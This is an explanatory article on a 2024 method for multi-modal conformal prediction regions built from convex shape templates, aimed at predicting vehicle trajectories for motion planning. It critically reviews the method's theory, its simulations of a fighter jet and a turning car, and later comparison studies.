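# Lars Lindemann and colleagues on multi-modal conformal prediction regions built from convex shapes

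## Why a car at an intersection needs more than one prediction region

*Multi-modal conformal prediction regions by optimizing convex shape templates* (2024), by Renukanandan Tumu, Matthew Cleaveland, Rahul Mangharam, George Pappas and Lars Lindemann, describes a way to predict where a vehicle may be a few seconds from now. The method produces a few simple shapes that together contain the true position with a probability the user chooses. The paper appeared in the proceedings of the sixth Learning for Dynamics and Control conference. The 2023 preprint, *Multi-Modal Conformal Prediction Regions with Simple Structures by Optimizing Convex Shape Templates*, lists Tumu and Cleaveland as equal contributors. All five were then at the University of Pennsylvania except Lindemann, who was at the University of Southern California. Lindemann has since moved to ETH Zürich, where he co-wrote *Multi-Variable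 Conformal Prediction* with Lützow, Garatti and colleagues (2026), which lists the 2024 method as one of the alternatives to its own.

A self-driving car has to plan around where other road users will be in a few seconds. It estimates this with a trajectory predictor, a model that takes an object's recent motion and outputs its expected future positions. The predictor may be a neural network trained on recorded movements or a simple physics model that assumes a car keeps its present speed and rate of turn. In the basic case, it outputs a single path with no estimate of its error. The residual, which is the true outcome minus the predicted one, can be tens of metres for a car turning at a junction. So the planner also needs a prediction region, a set of positions meant to contain the true one with, say, 90% probability.

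There is little reason to believe that residuals in traffic follow a bell curve. If a prediction region is based on that assumption, its stated probability is only as reliable as the assumption.

### From past errors to a guarantee

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and Glenn Shafer set out in a 2005 book, does not assume a normal distribution. The original form requires training a new model for every candidate outcome, which is impractical for a large neural network. Engineers therefore use split conformal prediction, which trains the model once and holds back some data for calibration.

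The procedure is short. Run the finished predictor on the n held-out cases. For each one, compute a nonconformity score, a number that measures how badly the true outcome fits the prediction; the distance between the two in metres will do for now. Choose a failure probability δ, which is 0.1 for a 90% region. Then sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the p-th smallest as the threshold, where

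p = (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up to a whole number.

For a new case, the region consists of every outcome whose score against the new prediction is no larger than the threshold.

With 99 held-out scores and δ = 0.1, p is 90, so the threshold is the ninetieth smallest error. With 100 scores, 90.9 rounds up to 91. The "+ 1" counts the new case, and it matters when data are scarce. With eight scores, p is 9, but there is no ninth score, so the threshold is infinite and the region is the whole plane. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in their survey *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, state that a finite threshold requires n to be at least (1 − δ)/δ, which is nine cases for 90% coverage and 99 for 99%.

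This works even if nobody understands the predictor or knows the data distribution, because the proof needs only that the n old scores and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. The new score is then equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 scores, so its chance of being among the p smallest is p/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − δ because p was rounded up.

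The threshold is the p-th smallest of the old scores. If a new score is above it, at least p scores are smaller, so its rank among all n + 1 scores is at least p + 1. If the new score is at or below the threshold, its rank is at most p, counting ties in its favour. The new score is therefore within the threshold exactly when it is among the p smallest of all n + 1, which has probability at least 1 − δ. The survey also gives an upper bound of 1 − δ + 1/(n + 1) on this probability when the scores have a continuous joint distribution. A bad predictor gets a large threshold, but its region is still valid.

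This probability accounts for randomness in both the held-out data and the new case. For any particular held-out set, the coverage (the share of new cases whose region contains the true outcome) is near the target but can differ from it. According to the survey, coverage follows a beta distribution across held-out sets when the data are independent and the scores are continuous. For a 90% target, the standard deviation is about three percentage points with 99 scores and about one with 999. An engineer who asks for 90% coverage with 99 recorded trajectories might well get 86%.

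### The score fixes the shape

The proof holds whatever the score measures. According to Lützow and colleagues, the form of the score determines the region's shape, and calibration sets only its size. If the score is the straight-line distance from the prediction, the outcomes that score at most C are the points within C of the prediction, which form a circle in the plane and a ball in space. If the score is the larger of the two errors along the map's axes, the region is a square.

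All of these regions have 90% coverage, but so would a region built from a poorly chosen score. A better score is therefore one that gives a smaller region. Jonkers, Duchateau and colleagues (2025), who apply the method to medical images in *Reliable Uncertainty Quantification for 2D/3D Anatomical Landmark Localization Using Multi-Output Conformal Prediction*, insist that coverage comes first and that one may shrink the region only as far as coverage allows.

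A circular prediction region works well when residuals scatter evenly around zero. If a model predicts a car's lane much more accurately than its speed, the errors stretch out along the road, and a circle large enough to contain them also covers the pavements on both sides. An ellipse would solve this problem, but the intersection that Tumu and colleagues use as their test case is harder.

In their scenario, a car drives straight for half a second and then continues straight, turns left or turns right, each with probability one third. The predictor extrapolates from the straight half-second alone. Five seconds later, the residuals lie in three clumps, one for each manoeuvre, so their distribution is multi-modal, meaning that it has several separate peaks. A 90% region may miss one car in ten, but each manoeuvre accounts for one car in three, so a region that left out the left turns would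 cover at most two thirds of the cars. Even if every car it missed were turning left, a 90% region would have to contain at least 70% of the left-turning cars.

Suppose a circle is centred on the straight-ahead prediction, and the cars that drive on end up closer to that point than the cars that turn. The cars that drive on then supply the smallest third of the scores, and the 90% mark for all cars falls at the 85% mark for the turning ones. The radius is therefore roughly the distance to a car that has turned, and the circle includes all the space within that distance. In a made-up example where turning cars finish 30 metres from the predicted point, the circle covers about 2,800 square metres. If each clump would fit in a circle of radius 5 metres, three such circles would cover less than 240 square metres in total.

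Moving the centre does not help much, and neither does replacing the circle with an ellipse or a box. These shapes are all convex, meaning they contain the straight line between any two of their points. A convex region that contains cars from all three clumps must therefore also contain the empty ground between them. Leaving that ground out requires a region in several pieces.

### What the planner does with it

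The empty ground matters when a planner uses the region to choose a path. Lindemann, Cleaveland, Gihyun Shim and Pappas (2023) had already used circular regions in a planner in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*. Their robot steers by model predictive control, which means it computes a series of control inputs for the next several steps, carries out the first, observes the scene and then recomputes the series. The method draws a ball around each predicted position of each pedestrian, with the conformal threshold C as the radius.

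The planner adds the ball's radius, C, to the distance the robot must keep from people. If that distance is half a metre, the robot stays at least C plus half a metre from each person's predicted position. A person who turns out to be C away from that position is then still at least half a metre from the robot. Each extra metre of radius keeps the robot a metre farther from the predicted position in every direction.

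The radii in that work were also large because the authors wanted the balls to hold at every step of the journey at once. They divided the allowed failure probability by the number of steps, since the chance that at least one ball fails is at most the sum of the separate chances. A 5% allowance over 20 steps leaves 0.25% for each. With 2,000 held-out trajectories, the quantile rule then selects the fifth-largest error. In a simulation with three pedestrians, 498 of 500 test trajectories stayed inside all their balls, while 475 would have met the target.

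This caution affects how the robot drives. When it fixed its entire plan at the start, with wide balls around the distant predictions, the sum of its squared speeds, a stand-in for distance travelled, averaged 414 over the test runs. Replanning at each step, with fresh predictions and smaller balls, reduced the average to 367.1. In a second simulation, of a car at an intersection with four pedestrians, the planner found no solution when it had to fix the whole plan at the start. Lindemann and colleagues also point to the "robot freezing problem", in which uncertainty about other people grows until the robot stops moving. A planner that has to keep out of a circle 60 metres across has little room left to drive through an intersection.

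### Earlier ways to get several pieces

Statisticians had known for years how to build a prediction region with several separate pieces. Jing Lei, James Robins and Larry Wasserman in 2011, and James Smith and colleagues in 2014, built the score from a kernel density estimate, which places a small bump of probability on every past data point and adds the bumps up. The score is the negative of the estimated density, so the region contains every outcome whose density exceeds some cut-off, and it splits when the data form separate clumps.

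These density-based regions are hard to beat on size, and Tumu and colleagues acknowledge that they can be small, but they object that the regions are hard for a planner to use. The outline of such a region is a contour line of a sum with one term per data point, while a planner needs an explicit constraint that it can check many times a second. If a deep neural network supplies the density, even recovering the outline is difficult. In 2022, Rafael Izbicki and colleagues and Xing Han and colleagues let the density vary with the input, but the same objection applies to the resulting shapes. The objection is reasonable, though the paper supports it by argument and does not time a planner on a density-based region.

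Shai Feldman, Stephen Bates and Yaniv Romano (2023) instead draw the region in a latent space, the internal coordinates that a neural network learns for the outcomes. They then map it back to the original space, where it can bend to follow the data. Bending makes the region small, but it also makes it non-convex, which gives a planner the same trouble as contour lines.

Another group of methods starts from several predictions for the same case. Two 2023 papers, one by Zhendong Wang and colleagues and one by Matteo Zecchin, Sangwoo Park and Osvaldo Simeone, build the region around a whole set of sampled futures. Tumu and colleagues note that their own method does not require a set of predictions. The predictor in their intersection example extrapolates one path from half a second of driving, so those methods would have no samples to build around. This advantage matters much less with a predictor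 that already samples left, straight and right.

Lindemann and colleagues wanted a small region that could consist of separate pieces, each simple enough for a planner to use directly. They state this as an optimization problem. They start with a family of scores with adjustable parameters, restricted so that the region is always a union of convex shapes, and find the parameters that minimize the region's volume while keeping its coverage at or above 1 − δ. They leave the predictor unchanged and derive the shapes from clusters of its past residuals. A convex shape around a curved cluster includes some empty space that a density contour would leave out, but they accept this because a planner can treat convex pieces as ordinary obstacles.

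## How the regions are built and what is proved about them

Tumu and colleagues first split the calibration data into a shape-fitting set and a threshold set. They use the first to fit the convex shapes that make up the region, and the second only at the end, to determine how large those shapes must be.

### Finding the clusters

Let Z₁, …, Z_m be the residuals in the shape-fitting set. The algorithm needs a map of where they are dense, and it gets one from a kernel density estimate. For residuals with a single coordinate, the estimated density at a point z is

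p̂(z) = [K((z − Z₁)/b) + … + K((z − Z_m)/b)] / (m b),

where K is the standard bell curve and b, the bandwidth, sets the width of the bump around each residual. In the plane the bumps are two-dimensional and the divisor is m b². A larger bandwidth smooths more. The paper's sentence on this point has it backwards, but its formula is the usual one. If b is too large, neighbouring clumps merge, and if it is too small, stray residuals become islands of their own. Tumu and colleagues pick b with Silverman's rule of thumb, a standard formula that uses the spread and the number of the data points.

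They then lay a grid over the residuals and approximate each cell's probability by multiplying the density at its centre by its volume. Starting with the densest cell, they add cells in order of decreasing density until the total probability passes 1 − δ. A finer grid gives smoother and smaller regions but takes more memory and time, both of which grow steeply with the number of coordinates. With 100 divisions per axis, a two-dimensional grid has 10,000 cells and a six-dimensional grid has a trillion.

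The mean-shift algorithm sorts the kept cells into clusters. From any starting point, it averages the nearby points, moves to that average and repeats until it stops at a local peak of the density. Each kept cell joins the cluster of its nearest peak. Tumu and colleagues chose this algorithm because it doesn't require the number of clusters to be set in advance. It does have its own bandwidth, which they estimate from the data with a standard software routine. They still tuned this estimate, adjusting it by a factor of 0.2 in both of their simulations.

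### Fitting a shape to each cluster

A shape template is a function f that is negative inside the shape, zero on its boundary and positive outside. For each cluster, the algorithm looks for the template parameters that

minimize the volume of {z : f(z) ≤ 0}, subject to f(z) ≤ 0 at every point of the cluster.

The user chooses one of three kinds of template beforehand. Calibration later replaces the limit 0 with another number t, and the last column shows the effect.

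| Template | f(z) | How the algorithm fits it | Effect of a limit t instead of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ellipsoid with centre c and matrix Q | (z − c)ᵀQ(z − c) − 1 | CMA-ES, an evolutionary search | multiplies every axis by √(1 + t) |
| Convex hull with sides j = 1, …, r | the largest of a_j·z − d_j | Quickhull, a geometric algorithm | moves every side out by t, if each a_j has length 1 |
| Box from lo to hi in each coordinate | the largest of lo − z and z − hi over the coordinates | takes the smallest and largest value in each coordinate | moves every side out by t |

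The convex hull is the smallest convex set that contains the cluster, so at this stage neither of the other templates can have a smaller area. But the hull may have many sides, while an ellipse in the plane takes only five numbers to describe. The box does not rotate, so it includes a lot of empty space when a cluster runs diagonally.

### One score from several shapes

The fitted shapes do not yet have guaranteed coverage, because they rest on an estimated density. Calibrating them all at once requires a single score, and the raw values of f are not comparable: for a box, f is a distance, while for an ellipsoid it is a squared distance relative to the ellipsoid's own size. Tumu and colleagues therefore compute f_k, the function of template k, at every residual in the shape-fitting set and set

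α_k = 1 / (the 1 − δ quantile of these values − the smallest of them).

The score of a residual z is then

R(z) = the smallest of α₁f₁(z), …, α_K f_K(z).

They take the smallest because an outcome needs to lie in only one of the K pieces. The quantile rule, applied to the scores of the threshold set, gives the threshold C. For a new prediction ŷ, the region is

{y : f_k(y − ŷ) ≤ C/α_k for at least one k},

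which is the union of the K resized templates, moved to the prediction.

The constant α_k depends on all the residuals, not just those in cluster k. At the intersection, each cluster holds about a third of the cars, so the 90% mark for the left-turn template comes from a car that did not turn left. The constant therefore mostly reflects how far away the other clusters are, and a template far from the rest moves its sides more for the same C. This choice of α_k is a convention, and a different one might give a smaller region.

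### An example on a line

Suppose the residuals are one-dimensional and fall near −5 or 5, and the fitting step has produced the intervals [−6, −4] and [4, 6], both with normalization α = 1. The threshold set has 19 residuals. One has absolute value 3.7, seventeen have absolute values between 4 and 5.9 (the largest of these is 5.9), and one has absolute value 6.4.

The seventeen residuals lie inside a template and have scores of zero or less. The residual of size 3.7 lies 0.3 outside its interval and the one of size 6.4 lies 0.4 outside, so their scores are 0.3 and 0.4. For 90% coverage, p is 20 × 0.9 = 18, and the eighteenth smallest score is 0.3. Each interval therefore grows by 0.3 at both ends. The resulting region is the union of [−6.3, −3.7] and [3.7, 6.3], with a total length of 5.2.

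When the score is the absolute value of the residual, the eighteenth smallest score is 5.9, and the region is the single interval from −5.9 to 5.9, which is 11.8 long. Both regions contain 18 of the 19 residuals. The single interval is more than twice as long because it includes the stretch between −3.7 and 3.7, which contains no residuals.

The threshold can also be negative. If eighteen of the residuals had been between 4.2 and 5.8 in size, C would have been −0.2 or lower, and both intervals would have shrunk.

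### The theorem and the need for separate data

Tumu and colleagues prove that if the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, the region contains the true outcome with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof adds little to the rank argument for ordinary split conformal prediction, which requires only that the scores be exchangeable. Once the templates and the constants α_k have been computed from the shape-fitting set, the score is a fixed formula, so exchangeable cases have exchangeable scores.

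The guarantee holds even if the density estimate is inaccurate, the clusters do not match real manoeuvres, or the search for an ellipsoid stops short of the minimum. Any of these may make the region larger.

The coverage guarantee fails if the same data are used both to fit the templates and to calibrate them. Suppose an engineer has nine residuals on a line, takes the interval from the smallest to the largest as the only template, and then calibrates on the same nine. Every score is zero or less, and the largest is zero. For 90% coverage the quantile rule picks the ninth smallest score, which is zero, so the interval doesn't change. A tenth residual is equally likely to take any of the ten ranks, and it falls outside the interval if it is the new smallest or largest, so the true coverage is 80%. The actual algorithm fits its templates to smoothed grid cells, so its shortfall may well be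 smaller, but the theorem no longer rules one out.

In their textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), Anastasios Angelopoulos, Rina Foygel Barber and Stephen Bates use all the data both to fit the score and to calibrate the regions only in full conformal prediction. This is the original form of the method. It takes more computation and needs a score that doesn't depend on the order of the data.

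In the code sample that Tumu and colleagues print in their paper, the fitting step uses one data set, Z_cal_one, and the calibration step uses another, Z_cal_two. The software package's entry in PyPI, the public index of Python software, is titled *Conformal Region Designer*, and its sample code passes Z_cal_one to both steps. The theorem does not cover a region made that way. Users can avoid this by calibrating on data that the fitting step has not used.

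### Whole trajectories

The 2023 pedestrian planner covered several future moments at once by dividing the failure probability by the number of time steps, which made its circles large. Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming*, avoid the division by giving each recorded trajectory a single score, its largest weighted error over all the time steps. If that error is within the threshold, the weighted errors at all the other steps are too. In their pedestrian simulation, with 20 steps and a 95% target, the regions contained 95.6% of whole trajectories on average, while the older method's much larger circles contained 99.5%.

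Errors usually grow with time, so without the weights the largest error would nearly always occur at the last step, and the first step would get a circle as large as the last. Cleaveland and colleagues find the weights by optimization.

Tumu and colleagues keep the maximum but choose the weights more simply. They run the template procedure separately for each future time τ, which gives a score R_τ for that time. The weight β_τ is 1 divided by the gap between the 1 − δ quantile of R_τ and its smallest value on the shape-fitting set. The score of a whole trajectory is

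R = the largest of β_τ R_τ(Z_τ) over all future times τ,

and the threshold set supplies one threshold for it. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true trajectory then lies in some piece at every time step.

The theorem allows the car to be in a different manoeuvre's piece at each time. With three pieces at each of five times, the region allows 3⁵ = 243 combinations, and only three of them follow one manoeuvre throughout. In some of the others, the car is in the left-turn piece at one time and the right-turn piece at the next. This makes no difference to a planner that avoids every piece at every time, since it has to avoid the same areas either way. It is a drawback for a planner that wants to wait until the other car has started to turn left and then ignore the other manoeuvres' pieces, because the theorem gives no probability that the car will stay in the left-turn pieces.

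### What the 90% refers to

The 90% coverage is an average over everything that may happen at the intersection, so a region can still reach it with only 70% of the cars that turn left, if it contains all the others. The density step probably makes such differences more likely because it discards the sparsest cells first, and most of those will belong to the manoeuvre with the most widely spread outcomes. An engineer who needs 90% coverage for left turns could set a separate threshold from recorded cars that turned left, if there are enough of them.

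Coverage can also vary with the input. According to DEEL's *Theory overview*, part of the documentation of a research project on dependable AI, a conformal method is likely to cover too little for some kinds of input and too much for others. The templates share this limitation with other methods. In *Volume Optimality in Conformal Prediction with Structured Prediction Sets*, Gao, Shan and colleagues (2025) cite earlier proofs that no method can guarantee the target for each individual input without further assumptions about the data.

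The templates' pieces keep the same shape and the same offset from the prediction for every input, so even a junction with no left turn gets a left-turn piece. This limitation matters little in the simulated intersection, where every car approaches in the same way. On real roads, cars come from several directions, so an engineer would have to measure residuals relative to each car's heading. Otherwise, the left turns of northbound and eastbound cars would end up in different clusters.

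### How small the region is

The algorithm in *Multi-modal conformal prediction regions by optimizing convex shape templates* minimizes the volume of each template around its own cluster before calibration. The final union of templates can therefore be larger than necessary, although the abstract describes the regions as "with minimum volume".

Suppose a cluster fills a strip 10 metres long and 2 metres wide, apart from one cell 5 metres to the side. The box has to contain that cell, so its area rises from 20 to about 70 square metres. Dropping the cell and making up its small probability with a slightly wider margin elsewhere would give a much smaller box, but the constraint does not allow this. Calibration cannot correct the shape afterwards because it moves all four sides by the same amount. The fitting step also does not account for overlaps between templates.

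Braun, Aolaritei and colleagues (2025) address size more directly in *Minimum Volume Conformal Sets for Multivariate Regression*, using a loss function to learn a minimum-volume covering set. The resulting score adapts to the input. Their sets come from norm balls, which include ellipsoids and boxes.

No method that works for every distribution can always produce regions of literally minimum volume. Gao and colleagues prove that if a procedure guarantees coverage 1 − δ for all distributions on a line, then for any ε below δ there is a distribution on which its expected length is at least that of the smallest set with probability 1 − δ + ε. For example, on some distribution, a 90% procedure will produce regions that are on average at least as long as the best possible 99.9% region. This is because a finite sample is not enough to distinguish a distribution spread evenly over an interval from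 one concentrated on many tiny specks scattered along it, and a region long enough to cover the first is far longer than the second requires.

They therefore compare regions only with the shortest union of k intervals. Their algorithm sorts the data and fills in a table. Each entry is the shortest total length of i intervals that cover a given share of the data, with the last interval ending at the j-th point. The algorithm computes each entry using those for i − 1 intervals, so it need not try every combination. They then calibrate the result on separate data. With n points in each half of the data, the final region is, with high probability, no longer than the shortest union of k intervals with slightly higher coverage, and the difference in coverage shrinks roughly like √(log n / n).

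They tried this on a mixture of three bell curves, one of them extremely narrow, with a coverage target of 80%. The smallest possible region has length 3.02. Their method produced a region of length 3.14 with three intervals, while a kernel density region with bandwidth 0.5 had length 4.48. The density region's length depended heavily on the bandwidth, but the choice of k made little difference as long as it was at least the number of peaks. The shape templates also start from a kernel density estimate, with one bandwidth for all clusters. A bandwidth that suits a wide cluster smooths a narrow one too much, which makes the narrow cluster's template larger than it needs to be.

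The theory is weaker for positions on a road, which have two coordinates. Gao, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Computing High-dimensional Confidence Sets for Arbitrary Distributions*, construct a union of ellipsoids, scale each one separately during calibration, and bound the total volume against the best union of k balls. The bound contains a factor of order log(k/γ)/γ, where γ is the slack in coverage. For three balls and a slack of five percentage points, this factor is about 80, before an unspecified constant, so the bound is too loose to be of much use at a road intersection. Tumu and colleagues prove no bound on volume, and their only evidence that their regions are small is the areas they measured.

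### What a planner gains from convex pieces

Jonkers and colleagues describe the method as ensuring "flexible but convex prediction regions", which is true of each piece but not of a union of separate pieces. The planner's problem also remains non-convex, because the free space around even a single circle is non-convex.

The convex pieces help the planner in more modest ways. To test whether a position is in the region, the planner evaluates K short formulas. If the position is outside a piece, some straight line separates the two, and the planner can forbid the whole side of the line that contains the piece. This gives it a linear constraint but also rules out some free ground. To find the point of the region nearest to the car, the planner solves one convex problem per piece and takes the smallest distance. *Conformal Prediction for Generative Models via Adaptive Cluster-Based Density Estimation*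 (2026) measures a region's complexity by its number of convex sets, on the grounds that searching a complex region for its best or worst point takes much more computation.

It is unclear how much planners need this simplicity. In *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (2026), convex over-approximations of the collision zones were too restrictive when several road users were present, and sometimes left the planner with no solution. The exact zones made the problem non-convex, but a general-purpose solver could still solve it in practice. However, those zones came from predicted covariances and are simpler than a density contour with thousands of terms.

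A more direct objection is that convex regions waste free space. *SCORE* (2026), a study of flight in enclosed spaces, criticizes convex templates for this around non-convex obstacles and includes a convex hull of this kind among its baselines. A hull around a curved band of turning cars would likewise take in the free space inside the curve.

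## The authors' simulations of a fighter jet and a turning car

Tumu and colleagues tested the shape templates in simulations of a fighter jet avoiding the ground and of the car at the intersection, with a coverage target of 90% in both. They compared the area of their regions with that of a circle calibrated in the ordinary way on the straight-line distance between prediction and outcome.

### The fighter jet

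The jet is an F-16 in an open-source flight simulator that Peter Heidlauf and colleagues published in 2018. The trajectory predictor is a recurrent neural network, which processes a series one step at a time. From the past 2.5 seconds of altitude and pitch angle (how far the nose points up or down), it predicts both for the next 2.5 seconds, in 25 steps. The network has two layers of 25 units and a linear output layer, and was trained on 1,500 simulated flights. For calibration and validation, Tumu and colleagues used 1,900 five-second flights: 627 for fitting shapes, 627 for setting the threshold and 646 for measuring coverage.

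The circle had an area of 0.205. The fitted regions were between 31.7% and 60.9% smaller, depending on the template, with areas of about 0.08 to 0.14. Tumu and colleagues attribute the reduction to the two coordinates having different units.

A made-up example shows why units matter. Suppose altitude errors reach 100 feet either way and pitch errors reach 2 degrees. The straight-line distance adds squared feet to squared degrees, so altitude dominates it, and a circle that holds all the errors needs a radius of about 100. That circle also includes pitch errors of up to 100 degrees, though they never exceed 2. Its area is about 31,400, while a 200 by 4 box has an area of 800, which is 97% smaller. If altitude is measured in metres instead, the radius drops to about 30 and the box is only 92% smaller, although the predictor and its errors are the same.

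The percentages for the jet therefore depend on the choice of units, which the text does not give. A circle with an area of 0.205 has a radius of about 0.26, so the altitude was probably not in feet.

An engineer could remove most of this handicap by dividing each error by its typical size before computing the distance, which turns the circle into an ellipse. Without that baseline, it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from using several pieces and how much came from using a shape other than a circle. The jet study is therefore decent evidence that fitting the region's shape to the errors helps, but weak evidence that splitting the region into pieces does.

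Fitting the shapes does not entirely remove the problem. Calibration enlarges a box by moving every side out by the same number, whether the units are feet or degrees. An ellipsoid avoids this because it grows in proportion along each axis.

### The turning car

The second simulation, of a turning car, is a better test of prediction regions made of separate pieces. The car has a position, a heading and a constant speed v, and its heading changes at the rate v·tan(ω)/L, where ω is the steering angle and L the distance between the axles. It drives straight for half a second and then makes one of three equally likely manoeuvres. The predictor averages the turn rate over that half second and assumes that the car will keep this rate and its current speed for the next five seconds, whichever manoeuvre follows.

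Tumu and colleagues simulated 10,000 runs and used 3,333 to fit the shapes, 3,333 to set the threshold and 3,334 for testing. They first fitted regions only for the position at the five-second mark. The region was 68.9% smaller than the circle with convex hulls, 66.9% smaller with ellipsoids and 59.4% smaller with boxes.

The ellipsoid templates took up about 6% more area than the hulls, and the boxes about 31% more. The extra 6% seems acceptable because an ellipse is a simpler shape.

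Mean coverage was close to 90% for every template over 10,000 random splits of the data. This suggests that the software works correctly, but it isn't evidence that the shapes are good, because the theorem guarantees the same coverage for badly chosen shapes. Given the sizes of the threshold and test sets, coverage on individual splits should vary around 90% with a standard deviation of roughly 0.7 percentage points for the car and 1.7 for the jet.

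Tumu and colleagues describe these splits in two slightly different ways. In the text, they reshuffle the shape-fitting set with the test set, but in a figure caption, they reshuffle the threshold set with the validation set. The caption is probably right, because it matches what they did for the jet. If so, the shapes stayed the same throughout, and the 10,000 splits do not show how much the area would vary with a different shape-fitting set.

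### Why the errors form three groups

The scenario's design produces the three clumps of residuals, because a predictor that has seen only straight driving fails to predict any turn. Lützow and colleagues later reused the scenario and found that the errors had nearly a single peak for predictions 0.2 seconds ahead but formed three groups at 3 seconds ahead.

Tumu and colleagues also make the prediction at the least favourable moment, just as the car starts to turn. Half a second later, the predictor would have half a second of turning data. If the driver held the wheel steady, the car would move at a constant speed and turn rate, as the predictor assumes, and most of the error would disappear. A real system predicts repeatedly as a car approaches, enters and leaves a junction. Its past errors would include moments when the manoeuvre is unclear and moments when it is obvious, and the same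 templates would have to cover both.

Real drivers also brake before they turn, whereas the simulated cars keep a constant speed. Braking would probably spread each group of errors out along the road, since some drivers slow down more than others, and this could make the groups overlap. It would probably also give a better predictor an early sign of the turn. Recorded traffic would show the combined effect, but neither study uses any.

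The intersection is still a fair example, because drivers do face moments when another car might go any of three ways, and a method for multi-modal errors needs a test case that produces them. But the 68.9% reduction comes from a case chosen to have large gaps between the groups, and it would be a mistake to expect as much on an ordinary stretch of road.

### The choice of baseline and bandwidth

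A single circle is a weak baseline here, since even three plain circles would do better. The simulation therefore does not show that density estimation, mean shift and fitted templates split the region better than a simpler method would.

Tumu and colleagues leave out the most important comparison, which is with the density-based regions of Lei, Robins and Wasserman. They don't measure how much extra area their convex pieces take up, although they had already computed the density estimate for the method's first step.

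The simulations also don't include a planner and go no further than measuring the regions' area. A smaller region doesn't always help a car get through, because the gap between the pieces for the left turn and for straight driving may be narrower than the car.

Tumu and colleagues scaled a bandwidth estimate by a factor of 0.2 in both studies. This may not contradict their description of the density step as "parameter-free", because the factor seems to belong to the clustering step. But someone still has to choose it, and the choice could matter a great deal. If mean shift merged the three manoeuvres into one cluster, the hull around it would include much of the area the method is supposed to exclude.

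The paper doesn't give the areas without the factor. The same value worked for both problems, which is mildly encouraging because they are so different. The coverage guarantee holds whatever the factor's value, as long as nobody chooses it by looking at the threshold set.

### Five moments at once

The last experiment builds regions for the car's position at five future time steps, with a 90% chance that all five contain the true position. The baseline is the time-series method of Cleaveland and colleagues, which scores a trajectory by its largest weighted error and gives each time step a single circle. With threshold C and weight α_t, the circle at step t has radius C/α_t.

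Cleaveland and colleagues choose weights that add up to 1 and minimize the 1 − δ quantile of the scores on a first data set. The exact version of this problem has a yes-or-no variable for every trajectory and every time step. They drop those variables and prove that the easier problem has the same minimum value. With 50 pedestrian trajectories of 20 steps each, this reduced the average solving time from about 0.5 to 0.2 seconds.

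The template regions were 68.17% smaller in total than the baseline regions. This is close to the reduction at the five-second mark alone, which makes sense if the latest moments account for most of the total area.

The baseline has a weakness beyond its round shape. Because the weights add up to 1, the radii r_t satisfy

C = 1 / (1/r₁ + … + 1/r_T),

so a small C requires a large sum of reciprocals. Take two steps with radii of 1 and 10 metres. Cutting the first radius by 10 centimetres raises the sum by 0.11, while halving the second raises it by only 0.10. The method therefore works hardest on the small early circles, although nearly all the area is in the late ones, and Tumu and colleagues compare total area.

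This probably explains only a small part of the 68%. Pang and Margellos (2025), in *Efficient Quantification of Time-Series Prediction Error*, keep the circles but minimize the sum of the radii. On four data sets, their regions were on average 14% to 17% smaller than those of Cleaveland and colleagues, so most of the reduction at the intersection must come from having separate pieces.

The joint guarantee covers only the five chosen moments, whereas the predictor outputs fifty positions. The user must also decide how much data to use for the shapes. Cleaveland and colleagues studied this choice for their own method, using the same F-16 simulator with altitude alone. When they used 400 of their 1,000 flights for the weights instead of 100, the regions became slightly narrower, but the standard deviation of the coverage rose from about 0.8 to 0.95 percentage points because fewer flights were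 left for the threshold. Tumu and colleagues split their calibration data evenly in both studies and did not try other proportions.

### Run times

Nearly all the computation takes place offline, before the vehicle drives. These are the average times that Tumu and colleagues measured for one future moment:

| Offline step | Fighter jet | Turning car |
|---|---|---|
| Density estimate | 0.29 s | 0.83 s |
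| Clustering | 7.42 s | 0.86 s |
| Fitting ellipsoids | 1.19 s | 3.76 s |
| Fitting convex hulls | 0.003 s | 0.002 s |
| Fitting boxes | 0.0009 s | 0.002 s |

Clustering took much longer for the jet than for the car, even though the jet study used fewer than a fifth as many trajectories to build the shapes. Mean shift clusters grid cells rather than trajectories, so the number of cells is a likely reason.

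The engineer can also calibrate in advance, so the vehicle only has to move the finished shapes to each new prediction and check whether positions fall inside them. Checking 3,334 points took 0.0029 seconds, or slightly under a microsecond per point. For the five moments together, preparation took 28 seconds and checking took 0.008 seconds. At the same rate, preparing for all fifty predictions would take nearly five minutes, which hardly matters because the engineer does it only once.

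These times show that a planner can check a position quickly, but not how long it would take to solve the harder problem of finding a path around the regions.

### A less favourable test

Pang and Margellos of Oxford also ran the shape templates on their four data sets. Two consist of simulated interacting particles with different amounts of noise, one of simulated drone flights, and one of daily Covid-19 cases in regions of the UK. A neural network made the predictions, and each method's regions had to contain whole trajectories. The table gives the total size of the regions for a 90% coverage target, averaged over 50 random splits.

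| Data set | Coordinates and steps | Trajectories for fitting shapes | Circles of Cleaveland and colleagues | Ellipsoid templates | Box templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particles, low noise | 2 and 25 | 250 | 0.81 | 1.02 | 1.55 |
| Particles, high noise | 2 and 25 | 250 | 5.07 | 5.50 | 7.30 |
| Drone | 3 and 10 | 100 | 9.2 | 207 | 925 |
| Covid-19 | 1 and 50 | 80 | 161 | 1,486 | 999 |

The result is the opposite of the one at the intersection. The ellipsoid templates were 8% and 26% larger than the circles on the particle data, about nine times as large as the intervals used in place of circles on the Covid-19 data, and more than twenty times as large as the balls used on the drone data.

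Pang and Margellos suspect that errors build up over the method's several fitting and estimation steps. The Covid-19 row supports this. With one coordinate, an ellipsoid and a box are both intervals, so the two templates should give nearly the same region, yet their totals differ by almost half. Scarce data is another likely cause, since a hundred residuals are very few for estimating a density in three dimensions. There is also no particular reason to expect separate groups of errors in these data sets, and without gaps to leave out, splitting the region into several pieces helps little.

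Pang and Margellos do not report which bandwidth they used in their test. On the low-noise particle data, their box regions covered 94.5% of trajectories on average, but the quantile rule with 250 threshold cases should give almost exactly 90%, so something may have gone wrong with the boxes. The ellipsoids had the right coverage on all four data sets but were larger than the circles on each one. The large reductions in region size at the intersection came with 3,333 runs for fitting the shapes and wide gaps between the groups of errors. An engineer who has neither should probably try the circles first.

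## Comparisons with joint calibration and with shapes that adapt over time

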